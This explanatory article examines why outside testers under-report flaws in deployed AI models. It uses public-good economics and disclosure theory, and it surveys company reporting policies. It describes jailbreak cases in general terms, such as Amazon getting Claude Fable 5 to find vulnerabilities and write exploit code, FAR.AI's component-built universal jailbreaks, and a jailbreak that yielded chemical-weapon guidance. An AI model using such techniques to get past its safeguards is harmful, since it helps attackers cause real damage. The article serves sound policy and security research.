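# Why outside testers may report too few flaws in deployed AI models

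## What is a flaw report on a released AI model, and what happens to it?

A flaw report is a private account of a fault in an AI system, sent to someone who can fix the fault, with enough detail for them to reproduce it. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which reply to a user's typed request, or prompt. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into computers, and add other safeguards. Outsiders still find ways past the safeguards after release, and the developer can usually respond if it learns of them. A released model's safety therefore depends in part on how many outsiders look for flaws, and on how many of those who find one report it to someone who can act.

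### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, and "flaw" is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source reporting tool, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. For example, the operator of a homework helper for schoolchildren might forbid it to swear or to write a pupil's essay. If it writes the essay whenever the request is in Welsh, that is a flaw, even if nobody intended harm. An incident is an event that has already caused harm or loss or broken a policy, such as a pupil getting the Welsh essay and handing it in. Security professionals use "vulnerability" for conditions that may lead to an incident, usually with an attacker in mind. The helper has a vulnerability if it obeys instructions hidden in an uploaded worksheet,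 because someone could use them to control its answers.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it past its safeguards. A narrow one might only make the homework helper swear, while a universal one would free it from its whole list of rules. A jailbreak can count as universal without working on every request. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, worries most about techniques that draw detailed answers to the majority of questions within a dangerous domain. The non-profit FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to work on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws before someone malicious does. A teacher who tries to make the helper swear before the class uses it is red-teaming.

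### Who tests, and when

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, classify testing by its distance from the developer. Employees do first-party testing, contractors do second-party testing, and third-party testers have no contract with the developer. (Many people use "third-party" more loosely, for anyone outside the company.) Outside testers include academics, who publish attacks at conferences, and hobbyists, who post them on social media. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs contests for a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. Governments have their own testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. Rival companies also test each other's models. Amazon, which builds its own models, found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude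 Fable 5 in June 2026.

The same organisation may do both private and public testing. Gray Swan runs private evaluations for AI developers, as well as public ones that it funds itself and keeps full editorial control over. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for several developers and publicly ranks released ones.

Before release, the developer picks the testers, decides what they may see and for how long, and routinely gets their results while it can still delay the launch. After release, anyone with an account can test the product that customers use, for as long as they like. But the developer may not know who is testing, and uninvited testers have no duty to report what they find.

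### From discovery to a grade

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has received reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988, divides the handling of a vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. These steps don't always happen in this order, and CERT/CC notes that each new recipient may have to validate the report again. For AI models, it is useful to divide the process into smaller steps, because reports stall between the ones CERT/CC lists.

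Testers discover flaws by trying things. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. A lone researcher might never have started, because developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful output, and a tester who does so risks being banned, sued or prosecuted. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith testers who keep to stated conditions will not face these consequences.

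The finder then has to choose whom to tell. The obvious choice is the developer, but a report can also go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a government agency, an incident database or a site that hosts models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre, Zhu and colleagues spoke to did not know these routes existed. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reviewed the published policies of 264 AI companies and found no public reporting channel at 36% of them. If a flaw is transferable, meaning it affects several developers' models, the finder has to write to each developer, because recipients do not pass reports on by default.

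Testers submit a flaw report by filling in a form or writing an email. Longpre and Appel propose that the report identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it breaks. For bad outputs, they also want a measure of how often these appear. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the route of access (website, programming interface or another firm's product), yet most forms have a field only for the model's name. A report can therefore fail because it lacks a detail that the tester had but wasn't asked for. Some flaws are also hard to report because possessing the evidence may be a crime, as when a model generates sexual images of children.

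Some channels are also open only to approved testers. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological and similar weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that testers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal findings without the developer's consent.

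Next, somebody sorts the incoming reports, and those rejected are usually out of scope. Eleven of the policies that Piao and colleagues read mention jailbreaking, and only three accept it. Companies that exclude some AI flaws mostly argue that the behaviour is expected or has no demonstrable impact; a few add that the flaw does not recur reliably or that they cannot patch it. Some exclusions are easy to defend. For example, OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that any search engine would find, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. But the programme also excludes jailbreaks in general, and OpenAI handles the serious ones through occasional private campaigns that researchers must apply to join.

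A report that survives sorting goes to someone who tries to reproduce the flaw. This is much harder than with ordinary software because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can trigger a flaw once and not the next time. Suppose a flaw appears in one attempt out of ten, and that attempts are independent. A reviewer who tries it five times has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of seeing nothing and closing the case. An attacker who tries twenty times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Developers set thresholds to keep reproduction manageable. For attacks that hijack an AI agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to recur at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). Such a rule spares reviewers many unreliable reports, but it also excludes the one-in-ten flaw, which a patient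 attacker can still use. Reproduction can also fail because the developer has since changed the model without telling anyone outside.

A flaw's grade determines how quickly people respond to it. Under Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that yield hacking help, an assessor scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could come across it. Together these give a level from 0 to 4, which the assessor may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 regardless of its other scores, so its grade can change as those tools improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model that discovers Log4Shell, a notorious software vulnerability, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score 0 today because every scanner now detects that vulnerability.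 Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a similar draft for all developers and is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

For now, developers mostly grade reports on their own models, often by rubrics they do not publish, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that they have a motive to give low grades. Amazon's finding shows why outsiders can't easily tell whether a low grade is fair. Anthropic reran the task, found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and classed the jailbreak as minor. The test was sensible, but Anthropic had an interest in the result, because the US government had just restricted its model in response to the report.

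### Fix, retest, publication

A developer has roughly three ways to deal with a jailbreak. It can retrain the model on examples of the attack paired with the desired response, which makes the model more likely to refuse. It can add or retrain a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Or it can search past conversations for signs of attempted jailbreaks and cut off the users responsible, which doesn't fix the flaw but makes it riskier to exploit. Large developers combine these methods. After the Amazon report, Anthropic chose a new classifier.

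Fixing a flaw in a trained model is not much like patching software. In 2026 the security start-up Hacktron AI used a vulnerability in OpenAI's forum software to get into an employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code repository, and reported it through OpenAI's bounty. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities, according to Rai in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*. An engineer can find and rewrite the lines that cause that kind of fault, and a correct repair stops the attack permanently. For a flaw in a trained model, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), nobody knows which lines of code to change. The developer can only make an attack less likely to succeed. In over 99% of cases, Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique that Amazon described, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information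 too limited to help an attacker.

Another difficulty is that blocking one jailbreak can leave its variants working. FAR.AI assembled attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques and, in July 2026, found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on the model Grok 4.5 and 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who blocked any one of those by its wording would have left hundreds of others. Google has said that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. Yet the same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a determined developer can evidently block whole families of known attacks. It still cannot block everything, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention another universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

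Fixing a flaw can also make a model less useful to everyone else. A classifier has a cut-off, and moving it to catch more attacks also catches more innocent requests. Anthropic admits that the classifier it built after the Amazon report flags harmless coding and debugging more often. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after the company retuned its biology safeguard in August, the system handed biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often in the company's tests. That drop gives a clearer idea of how much a safeguard can overblock. Software vendors seldom have to weigh a bug against their customers' convenience when they patch it. But a fix is easier to deliver when an AI model runs on the developer's own servers, because it reaches every user at once and nobody has to install it.

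A fix may only make a flaw less likely to recur, and may miss variants of it, so it needs a retest, ideally by someone other than whoever made the fix. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. An ordinary person who reports a flaw may never learn that a fix exists. Even FAR.AI, with all its contacts, finds that developers listen but set their own timetable and do not guarantee that they will act on a given finding.

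Publication comes last. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes coordinated disclosure in software as telling the vendor first, and the public only once the vendor has had enough time to deal with the flaw. The agreed silence, or embargo, traditionally lasted a few months. An NDA without an end date can stop publication altogether, and a tester who loses patience can post the jailbreak online early, while it still works.

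### Testing, finding and delivery

Arguments about whether there is enough outside testing often confuse three quantities: how much testing people do, how many flaws they find, and how many reports reach someone who can act on them. The number of reports delivered equals the amount of testing, times the flaws found per unit of testing, times the share of those flaws that are successfully reported. A fall in reports could therefore mean that people are testing less, that the model has improved, or that testers are finding as many flaws as before but reporting fewer, and each calls for a different response.

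The amount of testing is hard to measure. On Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while its 500 expert-guided ones produced 385. An hour of skilled work is therefore not equivalent to an hour of blind search, and a headcount such as Gray Swan's 23,000 red-teamers does not give the hours of either. It is also hard to tell how many reports reach developers. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* puts submissions to that independent bounty programme at hundreds a month, but a submission there is not yet a report in the hands of the developer concerned. Even a report sent to the developer's own address may not arrive in any useful sense. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, at the address it gives for such reports, about a universal jailbreak he had found. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step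 guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

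## Why would outside testers supply too few reports?

Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI took up his time. If the company had acted on it, it would mainly have helped people a chemical weapon might otherwise have hurt, none of whom would have known his name or paid him. When one person bears the burden of an activity and many others benefit, economists expect people to do too little of it.

### The public-good argument

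A public good benefits even people who did not pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) contrasts public goods with three other kinds of goods. Oil is a private good because its owner can keep others from using it and it can be burned only once. Fish in the open ocean also run out, but nobody can keep other boats away. The publisher of an academic journal can shut out non-subscribers, but one person's reading leaves just as much for the next. A stable climate is a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's.

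A fixed flaw in a widely used AI model is much like a stable climate, because nobody can sell the resulting safety separately to each person who benefits from it. The flaw report is a little different. The tester can keep it secret or sell it until someone else has it, which is why a bounty can buy reports.

Outside testers may report too few flaws because most of the benefit goes to other people. Testers have to search for flaws, write up what they find so that a stranger can reproduce it, and accept some risk of losing an account or being sued. The people who benefit include some who never use AI, such as a pensioner whom a fraudster would have cheated with a jailbroken chatbot if the flaw had not been fixed.

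The developer is the obvious buyer of these reports, but it has reason to pay only to avoid its own losses, such as lost customers, bad publicity and the cost of cleaning up. Blomquist and colleagues make the same point about AI safety in general, arguing that a company pays the whole cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit. This premise is the most open to dispute, because a developer that has boasted about its safeguards may lose more from an embarrassing jailbreak than the public does, especially if the jailbreak only makes the model swear. The premise is much safer when the model helps someone make a chemical weapon, because the harm could exceed the value of everything the company owns.

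The last premise is that the other beneficiaries won't pay either. Each gains only a little, and does so whether or not they contribute, so they free ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving others to pay. This leads to under-provision, which means that supply stops below the level at which one more report would cost society as much as it is worth.

The economist Paul Samuelson stated the condition for the right level in a 1954 paper, *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. Society should keep adding units of a public good until the benefits of one more unit, summed over everyone who enjoys it, equal its cost:

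MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, and so on, and MC is the marginal cost. Suppose another day of testing costs $1,000 and is worth one cent to each of a million users. It is worth $10,000 in total, so it should go ahead, but no user would pay more than a cent for it. Charging people what they say the testing is worth to them doesn't solve the problem because, as Samuelson stressed, everyone then gains by understating its value to them.

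### How far effort falls short

Samuelson's condition gives the right amount of effort, but not the amount people supply when left to themselves. The economist Hal Varian modelled that amount in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), for computer systems that depend on several people's efforts. Each person chooses an amount of effort x, at a cost of c per unit, and gets a value v if the system works. The system works with probability P, which rises with effort, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each person therefore chooses x to maximise v × P − c × x.

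The outcome depends on how the efforts combine, and Varian uses a city wall to compare three cases. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the lowest point, where attackers can climb over. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one counts.

Under total effort, each person wants work to continue until v × P′ = c, where P′ is the extra probability from one more unit of effort. The person with the highest ratio of v to c wants the most effort and supplies all of it, while everyone else free rides. Even that person does too little, because they count only their own v, and Samuelson's condition uses the sum of everyone's.

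The gap widens as more people depend on the system. Suppose that everyone values a working system at ten times the cost of a unit of effort, and that the chance it works is P = 1 − e^(−X), where X is total effort. If people each decide for themselves how much effort to make, they stop when the chance of failure is 10%, whether there are four of them or a hundred. The best level of effort for the group would leave a 2.5% chance of failure with four people and 0.1% with a hundred.

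The wrong party may also do the testing. An outside specialist might have too little at stake to start, so a developer with a lot at stake does all the testing itself, even though the specialist could do it for a third of the cost. Paying the specialist would then save money even if it led to no extra testing.

Varian's best-shot case has the same equilibrium as his total-effort case. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains from working harder than the least careful person, so the person with the lowest ratio of v to c sets the limit for everyone. Effort may fall even lower if people expect each other to slack. But if people are identical and coordinate on the best outcome, they supply the right amount of effort, so public goods aren't always under-supplied.

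Outside testing has elements of all three cases. It is partly total effort, because testers who try different kinds of attack add to each other's coverage. It is partly best shot, because only the most skilled tester may be able to break a well-defended model. Across developers it is weakest link, because someone who wants help with a weapon can use whichever capable model has the poorest safeguards. If three developers fix a transferable flaw and a fourth ignores it, that person can still exploit it in the fourth developer's model.

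Varian also models an attacker, whose effort cancels out the defender's. The attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the attacker has the lower ratio, it keeps going and the defender has to make as much effort as it can. Suppose that effort costs both sides 1 per unit and that breaking a model is worth 5 to the attacker. A developer that counts only its own loss of 3 has the higher ratio, so the attacker keeps going. If the developer also counted a loss of 10 to the public, it would have 13 at stake and the attacker would give up. Varian's remedy for the total-effort case is a fine on whoever can prevent failure at the lowest cost, equal to the losses that failure imposes on everyone else.

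### The tester's decision

For an individual tester, the question is whether testing pays:

net gain = pay + credit − work − expected legal and account losses

An expected loss is the size of the loss times its probability, so a 1% chance of a $500,000 lawsuit counts as $5,000. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) applies a similar calculation to people who hunt software bugs. A hunter gets a bounty and some reputation for being the first to find a bug. The hunter joins only if these rewards, minus the effort of searching, make up for the burden of taking part. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) adds the wish to do a public service, which can count as part of credit.

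In an invented example, finding and reporting a flaw takes a tester $8,000 worth of work and carries a legal risk equivalent to $5,000, while publishing it would earn the tester credit worth $2,000. The flaw affects four developers. Fixing it saves each developer $3,000 and saves the public $10,000 per developer, so the find is worth 4 × ($3,000 + $10,000) = $52,000 to society. Each developer will pay at most the $3,000 it saves.

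| Arrangement | Pay | Credit | Work | Legal risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer pays | 3 | 2 | −8 | −5 | −8 |
| All four pay | 12 | 2 | −8 | −5 | +1 |
| All four pay, under an NDA | 12 | 0 | −8 | −5 | −1 |
| Safe harbour, one developer pays | 3 | 2 | −8 | 0 | −3 |
| Safe harbour, all four pay | 12 | 2 | −8 | 0 | +6 |

When only one developer pays, a sensible tester won't pursue a find worth 52, even though it would take only 8 of work. Pooled payment reflects what the flaw costs all four developers instead of just one, which adds 9 to the tester's payoff. That is just enough to make the work worthwhile here, and an NDA that removes the credit would undo it. An embargo with an end date would keep most of the credit, since the tester could still publish later. A safe harbour removes the legal risk but doesn't pay for the work, so it isn't enough by itself when only one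 developer pays. Combined with pooled payment, it leaves some margin for things to go wrong.

None of these arrangements draws on the 40 that the public saves. Public funding could, and so could Varian's fine. A developer liable for the public's loss of 10 as well as its own loss of 3 would pay up to 13. The tester would then come out at +2 with a single payer and no safe harbour. However, liability can also make a developer less eager to hear about flaws.

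The example overstates the tester's expected reward by treating success as certain. Suppose only half of such searches find anything. The work and the legal risk stay the same, but the expected pay and credit halve. Even with all four developers paying, the tester now expects 7 − 13 = −6, while the search is still worth 26 to society. A bounty that pays only for successful reports therefore has to be large enough to cover the failed searches too.

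The burden of testing also affects who searches. In the model of Oyama and colleagues, anything that makes it more burdensome to take part in a bounty drives away good-faith hunters but not attackers, who never submit reports. In their base calibration, an increase in this burden cuts the number of expert hunters from about 26 to about 9. Those who stay search harder, but total searching still falls. Park and Park prove a related result for many hackers, where attackers tend to value a find more than good-faith testers do. When a system is burdensome to examine, for example because its owner might sue, an attacker is more likely to find its flaws first.

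This carries over only partly to AI models, because a developer can ban an attacker's account as easily as a tester's. But a banned attacker can open another account under a false name. A tester who wants a bounty or credit usually has to give their name, and a lawsuit threatens only people the developer can identify.

### Don't people do this for fun?

People jailbreak models for fun, for status or out of conviction, and many would do it unpaid. If someone enjoys the search so much that the work term falls from 8 to 0, their payoff without a bounty is 2 − 5 = −3, or +2 under a safe harbour. Legal risk is what deters such people, and removing it makes bounties unnecessary for them.

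Experience with software gives this objection some support. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty at the start of February 2026. In October, Stenberg (2026), who leads the project and is well placed to know, wrote in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that good reports were arriving in large volumes again. However, AI tools had made bugs much easier to find in the meantime.

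Curiosity may lead testers to discover plenty of flaws and still leave developers with too few private, reproducible reports they can use. Someone who posts a jailbreak on social media gets the credit at once, whether or not the developer hears about it first, and attackers can read the post too. Testers who become famous usually do so for spectacular jailbreaks of well-known models, and rarely for measuring how often a flaw recurs, checking whether last month's fix still holds, or reporting a flaw to every affected developer.

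### Can there be too much testing?

Bounty programmes usually pay only the first valid report of a flaw. Each person who joins the search lowers everyone else's chance of being paid but has no reason to care about that, so a large enough bounty attracts too many people.

Suppose each tester does work worth 8 and has an even chance of finding the flaw worth 52, independently of the others, leaving aside credit and legal risk. The first tester's search is worth 26. The second adds 13, because it matters only if the first fails, and a third adds 6.5, which is less than the 8 of work it takes. Samuelson's condition therefore calls for two testers. If the prize is the full 52, and is awarded at random when more than one tester finds the flaw, six testers can expect to gain by entering. Their duplicated searching takes 48 of work in total, nearly as much as the find is worth. If the prize is 12,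 the most that the four developers would pay, nobody enters. A prize between about 22 and 27 attracts exactly two testers.

So the objection is right that paying a tester the full social value of a find would be a mistake. But that does not mean today's prizes are too high, because a developer that bases prizes only on its own savings will tend to set them too low.

Software projects receive too many reports of some kinds. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, on "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools." Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, according to Oyama and colleagues. Many reports are also wrong. Sims writes in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that the share of reports to curl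 that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to below 5% by 2025.

The public-good argument leaves out the time spent reading bad reports, which the senders don't pay for. In 2025, curl's maintainers had to reject at least 19 reports for each real one. With 19 bad reports for each good one, the find in the example, worth $44,000 after subtracting the tester's work, remains worth having unless each rejection costs more than about $2,300. But a single developer saves only $3,000 from the find, so it would lose money once a rejection cost more than about $160, even if it paid the tester nothing. Junk reports can therefore lead a developer to stop accepting outside reports when society would still benefit from them.

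Rules that keep out bad reports also keep out some good ones. Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open at once. According to Sims, the limit at first blocked a seven-person team, Bynario, from submitting five of the more than 50 vulnerabilities it had found in three weeks with ChatGPT's help. One of the delayed vulnerabilities could have fetched up to $200,000 on the black market. In Oyama and colleagues' model, such rules help a vendor only if the cost of handling reports is above a threshold, which rises with the cost of a breach. Such rules are therefore a poor way to save on reading reports of flaws that might help someone build a weapon.

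### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

A more basic objection, from the early 2000s, is that a report may do no good even when it costs nothing to produce. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla compared two ways a software vulnerability can come to light. In the better case, a good-faith finder tells the vendor, which announces the vulnerability and a fix together. Attackers read the announcement and attack users who have not yet installed the fix, causing damage C_pub. In the worse case, attackers find the vulnerability first and exploit it secretly until someone notices, causing damage C_priv. The vendor then announces a fix, and C_pub follows as before.

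If the finder keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the vulnerability, there are no attacks at all. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected cost only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that attackers would have found the vulnerability themselves. If the secret attacks cost a quarter as much as the public ones, p has to be above 80%. If they cost the same, it has to be above 50%.

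Rescorla doubted that p was nearly that high. If a program contained a limited stock of vulnerabilities, people should find fewer of them as it aged. He examined 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government index and found little sign of such a decline. On the reading most favourable to disclosure, half of the stock would disappear in about two and a half years. But the data were also consistent with no decline at all. In that case the stock is practically endless, two people seldom find the same vulnerability, and removing one barely hinders attackers. He noted that a finder may still profit from publicity or from selling security services, so the private gain could come at society's expense, the reverse of the public-good argument.

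One early reply was that finds are not independent. Simon (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing-list message with the same title as the paper, wrote that in his experience other people tended to find the same bugs as he did. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) later estimated the overlap at about 8% for vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft. The Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017) estimated 15–20% a year, and the RAND Corporation under 6% for a set of about 200 vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop.

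These figures are too low to meet Rescorla's condition unless secret attacks do several times as much harm as public ones. They also cast doubt on the four-developer example, because its 52 assumes that attackers would have found the flaw. If the chance of that is p, the find is worth 52 × p, which exceeds the 8 of work only when p is above about 15%. The measured overlap slightly overstates p, since it includes other good-faith finders. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that the value of a find depends on whether attackers would exploit the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it.

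A better reply for AI models is that C_pub is often small. In Rescorla's account, disclosure does harm because the announcement reaches attackers before users have installed the fix. But when a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can receive a report privately and protect every user at once. Rescorla allowed that finding vulnerabilities might be worthwhile if vendors could fix them without disclosing them. If the attacks that follow disclosure do only a tenth as much harm as the secret ones would have, p needs to be only about 9%. This reply doesn't cover models that people can download and run themselves. The developer can't recall those copies, so a published jailbreak may keep working on them indefinitely.

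The other half of the objection, that many flaws remain, is stronger for some AI models than it ever was for software. Hundreds of universal jailbreaks work on Grok 4.5, so an attacker who lost one could easily use another. Another report on that model is worth very little unless it leads the developer to improve the model's safeguards as a whole. But on a model where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, such as Claude Fable 5, a report of one would be valuable, because attackers have few alternatives and because it may expose a kind of attack that the developer hadn't considered. Rescorla limited his argument to new instances of known kinds of vulnerability, and accepted that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile.

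### When AI does the searching

AI has weakened Rescorla's case by making it much more likely that two people will find the same flaw. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models could rediscover 95 real software vulnerabilities that AI had found before. The best single model rediscovered 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. Three inexpensive models together found 70 for $66, or less than a dollar per vulnerability.

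The benchmark probably overstates the overlap for vulnerabilities in general, because it includes only those that an AI had already found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) had earlier reported much weaker results. The best model, GPT-5.5, found two of six target vulnerabilities, even when the researchers pointed it to the right file. Both benchmarks concern software, and nobody has measured the overlap for jailbreaks in the same way. But FAR.AI's randomly assembled attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded, which suggests that an attacker can find a jailbreak for a poorly defended model without much skill.

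Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, take this trend to its limit. They argue that once searching costs almost nothing, attackers will find a flaw with or without disclosure. That pushes p towards 1, where disclosure satisfies Rescorla's inequality whenever secret attacks do any harm. Attackers still have an advantage, though, because a software vendor has to find the flaw, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only something that works. Attackers would keep this advantage if both sides got the same AI model at the same time, so Landolt and colleagues recommend giving defenders the model first. The developer of a hosted AI model at least doesn't have to wait for users to install a patch.

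When searching takes little effort, another good-faith tester is also more likely to report the same flaw. A single report may then only bring the fix forward by a few days or weeks. For some flaws, that could still matter a great deal, depending on what attackers could do in the meantime.

AI also changes the tester's sum. Suppose it cuts the work in the four-developer example from 8 to 1. With one payer and no safe harbour, the tester still loses, at 3 + 2 − 1 − 5 = −1, and the legal risk is now by far the largest deduction. A safe harbour would raise the total to +4, so a single payer would be enough. The work may not fall that far, though. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that AI will make unverified reports easy to produce, while checking and fixing remain scarce. If a tester skips the checking, the developer has to do it.

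## Is there evidence that too few reports reach developers?

A researcher would need two numbers to measure a shortage of reports directly: how many serious flaws a model has, and how many of them its developer has heard about. Nobody knows the first number for any large model, and most developers don't publish the second. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it fits more than one explanation.

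Researchers have more data on vulnerabilities in ordinary software than on jailbreaks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses 176,384 entries from the public register of software vulnerabilities, dated January 2024 to October 2026. Entries can credit the finder, so researchers can count how many vulnerabilities each person or team found in a month. Jailbreaks have no comparable register, and figures on them are published only occasionally. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on a safeguard that Anthropic was developing, mentions 113 jailbreak reports, which testers sent through the bounty platform HackerOne over thousands of hours of work. That is one report for tens of hours, but it comes from a single programme, and Anthropic had not yet deployed the safeguard.

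Even with full access, a count depends on what qualifies as one jailbreak. In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 components, which combine in more than 100 million ways. Two attacks that share most of their components could count as one flaw or two. The count also depends on who or what judges whether an attack worked. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), annotators upheld only about 60% of an automated judge's verdicts that a model was vulnerable. FAR.AI's automated judge instead tended to miss jailbreaks. It missed 23.6% of the jailbroken responses and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others.

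### Signs of a shortage

There is too little testing if another day of it would be worth more than it costs. Evidence for this would be that extra testing keeps finding serious flaws at low cost and that developers then fix them. More testing achieves little if developers don't act on the results.

If skilled testers work independently on the same model and seldom find the same flaws, there are probably many more that nobody has found. That would be evidence that testers find too few flaws, which is a different problem from reporting too few of the ones they find.

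The most direct way to find out whether too few reports reach developers would be to ask testers what they found and never reported, or to check whether jailbreaks that outsiders know about appear in the developer's records. Piao and colleagues recommend that researchers study bug hunters' experience of reporting AI flaws, but their own study examines the policies that companies publish.

### What 264 companies publish

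Piao and colleagues took their 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products, in nine categories that range from chatbots to data-science platforms. For each company, they searched a database of security contact files, the main bounty platforms and the web, then checked the company's own site. They found a policy or contact for 168 companies and none for the other 96 (36%). About 40% of the 264 ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the other 21 with a policy or contact gave little more than an email address.

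Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Jailbreaking was in scope in three of the 11 policies that mentioned it. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, was in scope in 10 of 14, and attacks that copy the model were in scope in 9 of 10. Companies were much more willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their data or property than reports of harmful answers obtained by jailbreaking.

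Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

| Profile | Companies | Approach to AI flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | States which AI flaws to report, or gives a separate address for them | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Silent | 115 | Accepts security reports, with no mention of AI in its own policy | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
| Restrictive | 103 | Has no channel (96) or refuses AI reports (7) | Otter, Tripadvisor |

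The profiles are a better guide to how clearly a company writes about AI flaws than to what it does with a report. The "proactive" label is generous, since Google received it while refusing reports of jailbreaks, and OpenAI received it while sending AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool in the silent group, has fixed AI vulnerabilities of a kind its policy doesn't mention.

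The study also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database, up to December 2024, and with 260 academic articles. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage, which probably inflates the share of misinformation. Policies also lagged behind research. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copies a model by querying it. Google and Microsoft were the first companies to invite reports of such attacks, in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks.

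The 36% figure is weak evidence about the most widely used models, because each company counts once, whatever its size. Only 8% of companies that supply AI models had no channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms. Piao and colleagues could not observe private bounties or internal testing, and they tracked policies only up to August 2025. Anthropic has since opened a channel, with no NDA required, where anyone can report jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5. But in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

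Policies are also only an indirect measure of how many reports companies receive. Testers can report flaws through a friend at a company that has no reporting form, and a company with an excellent form may still receive no reports. But the study does show that a stranger who jailbreaks a model will often find no official place to send the details.

### Flaws that survive release

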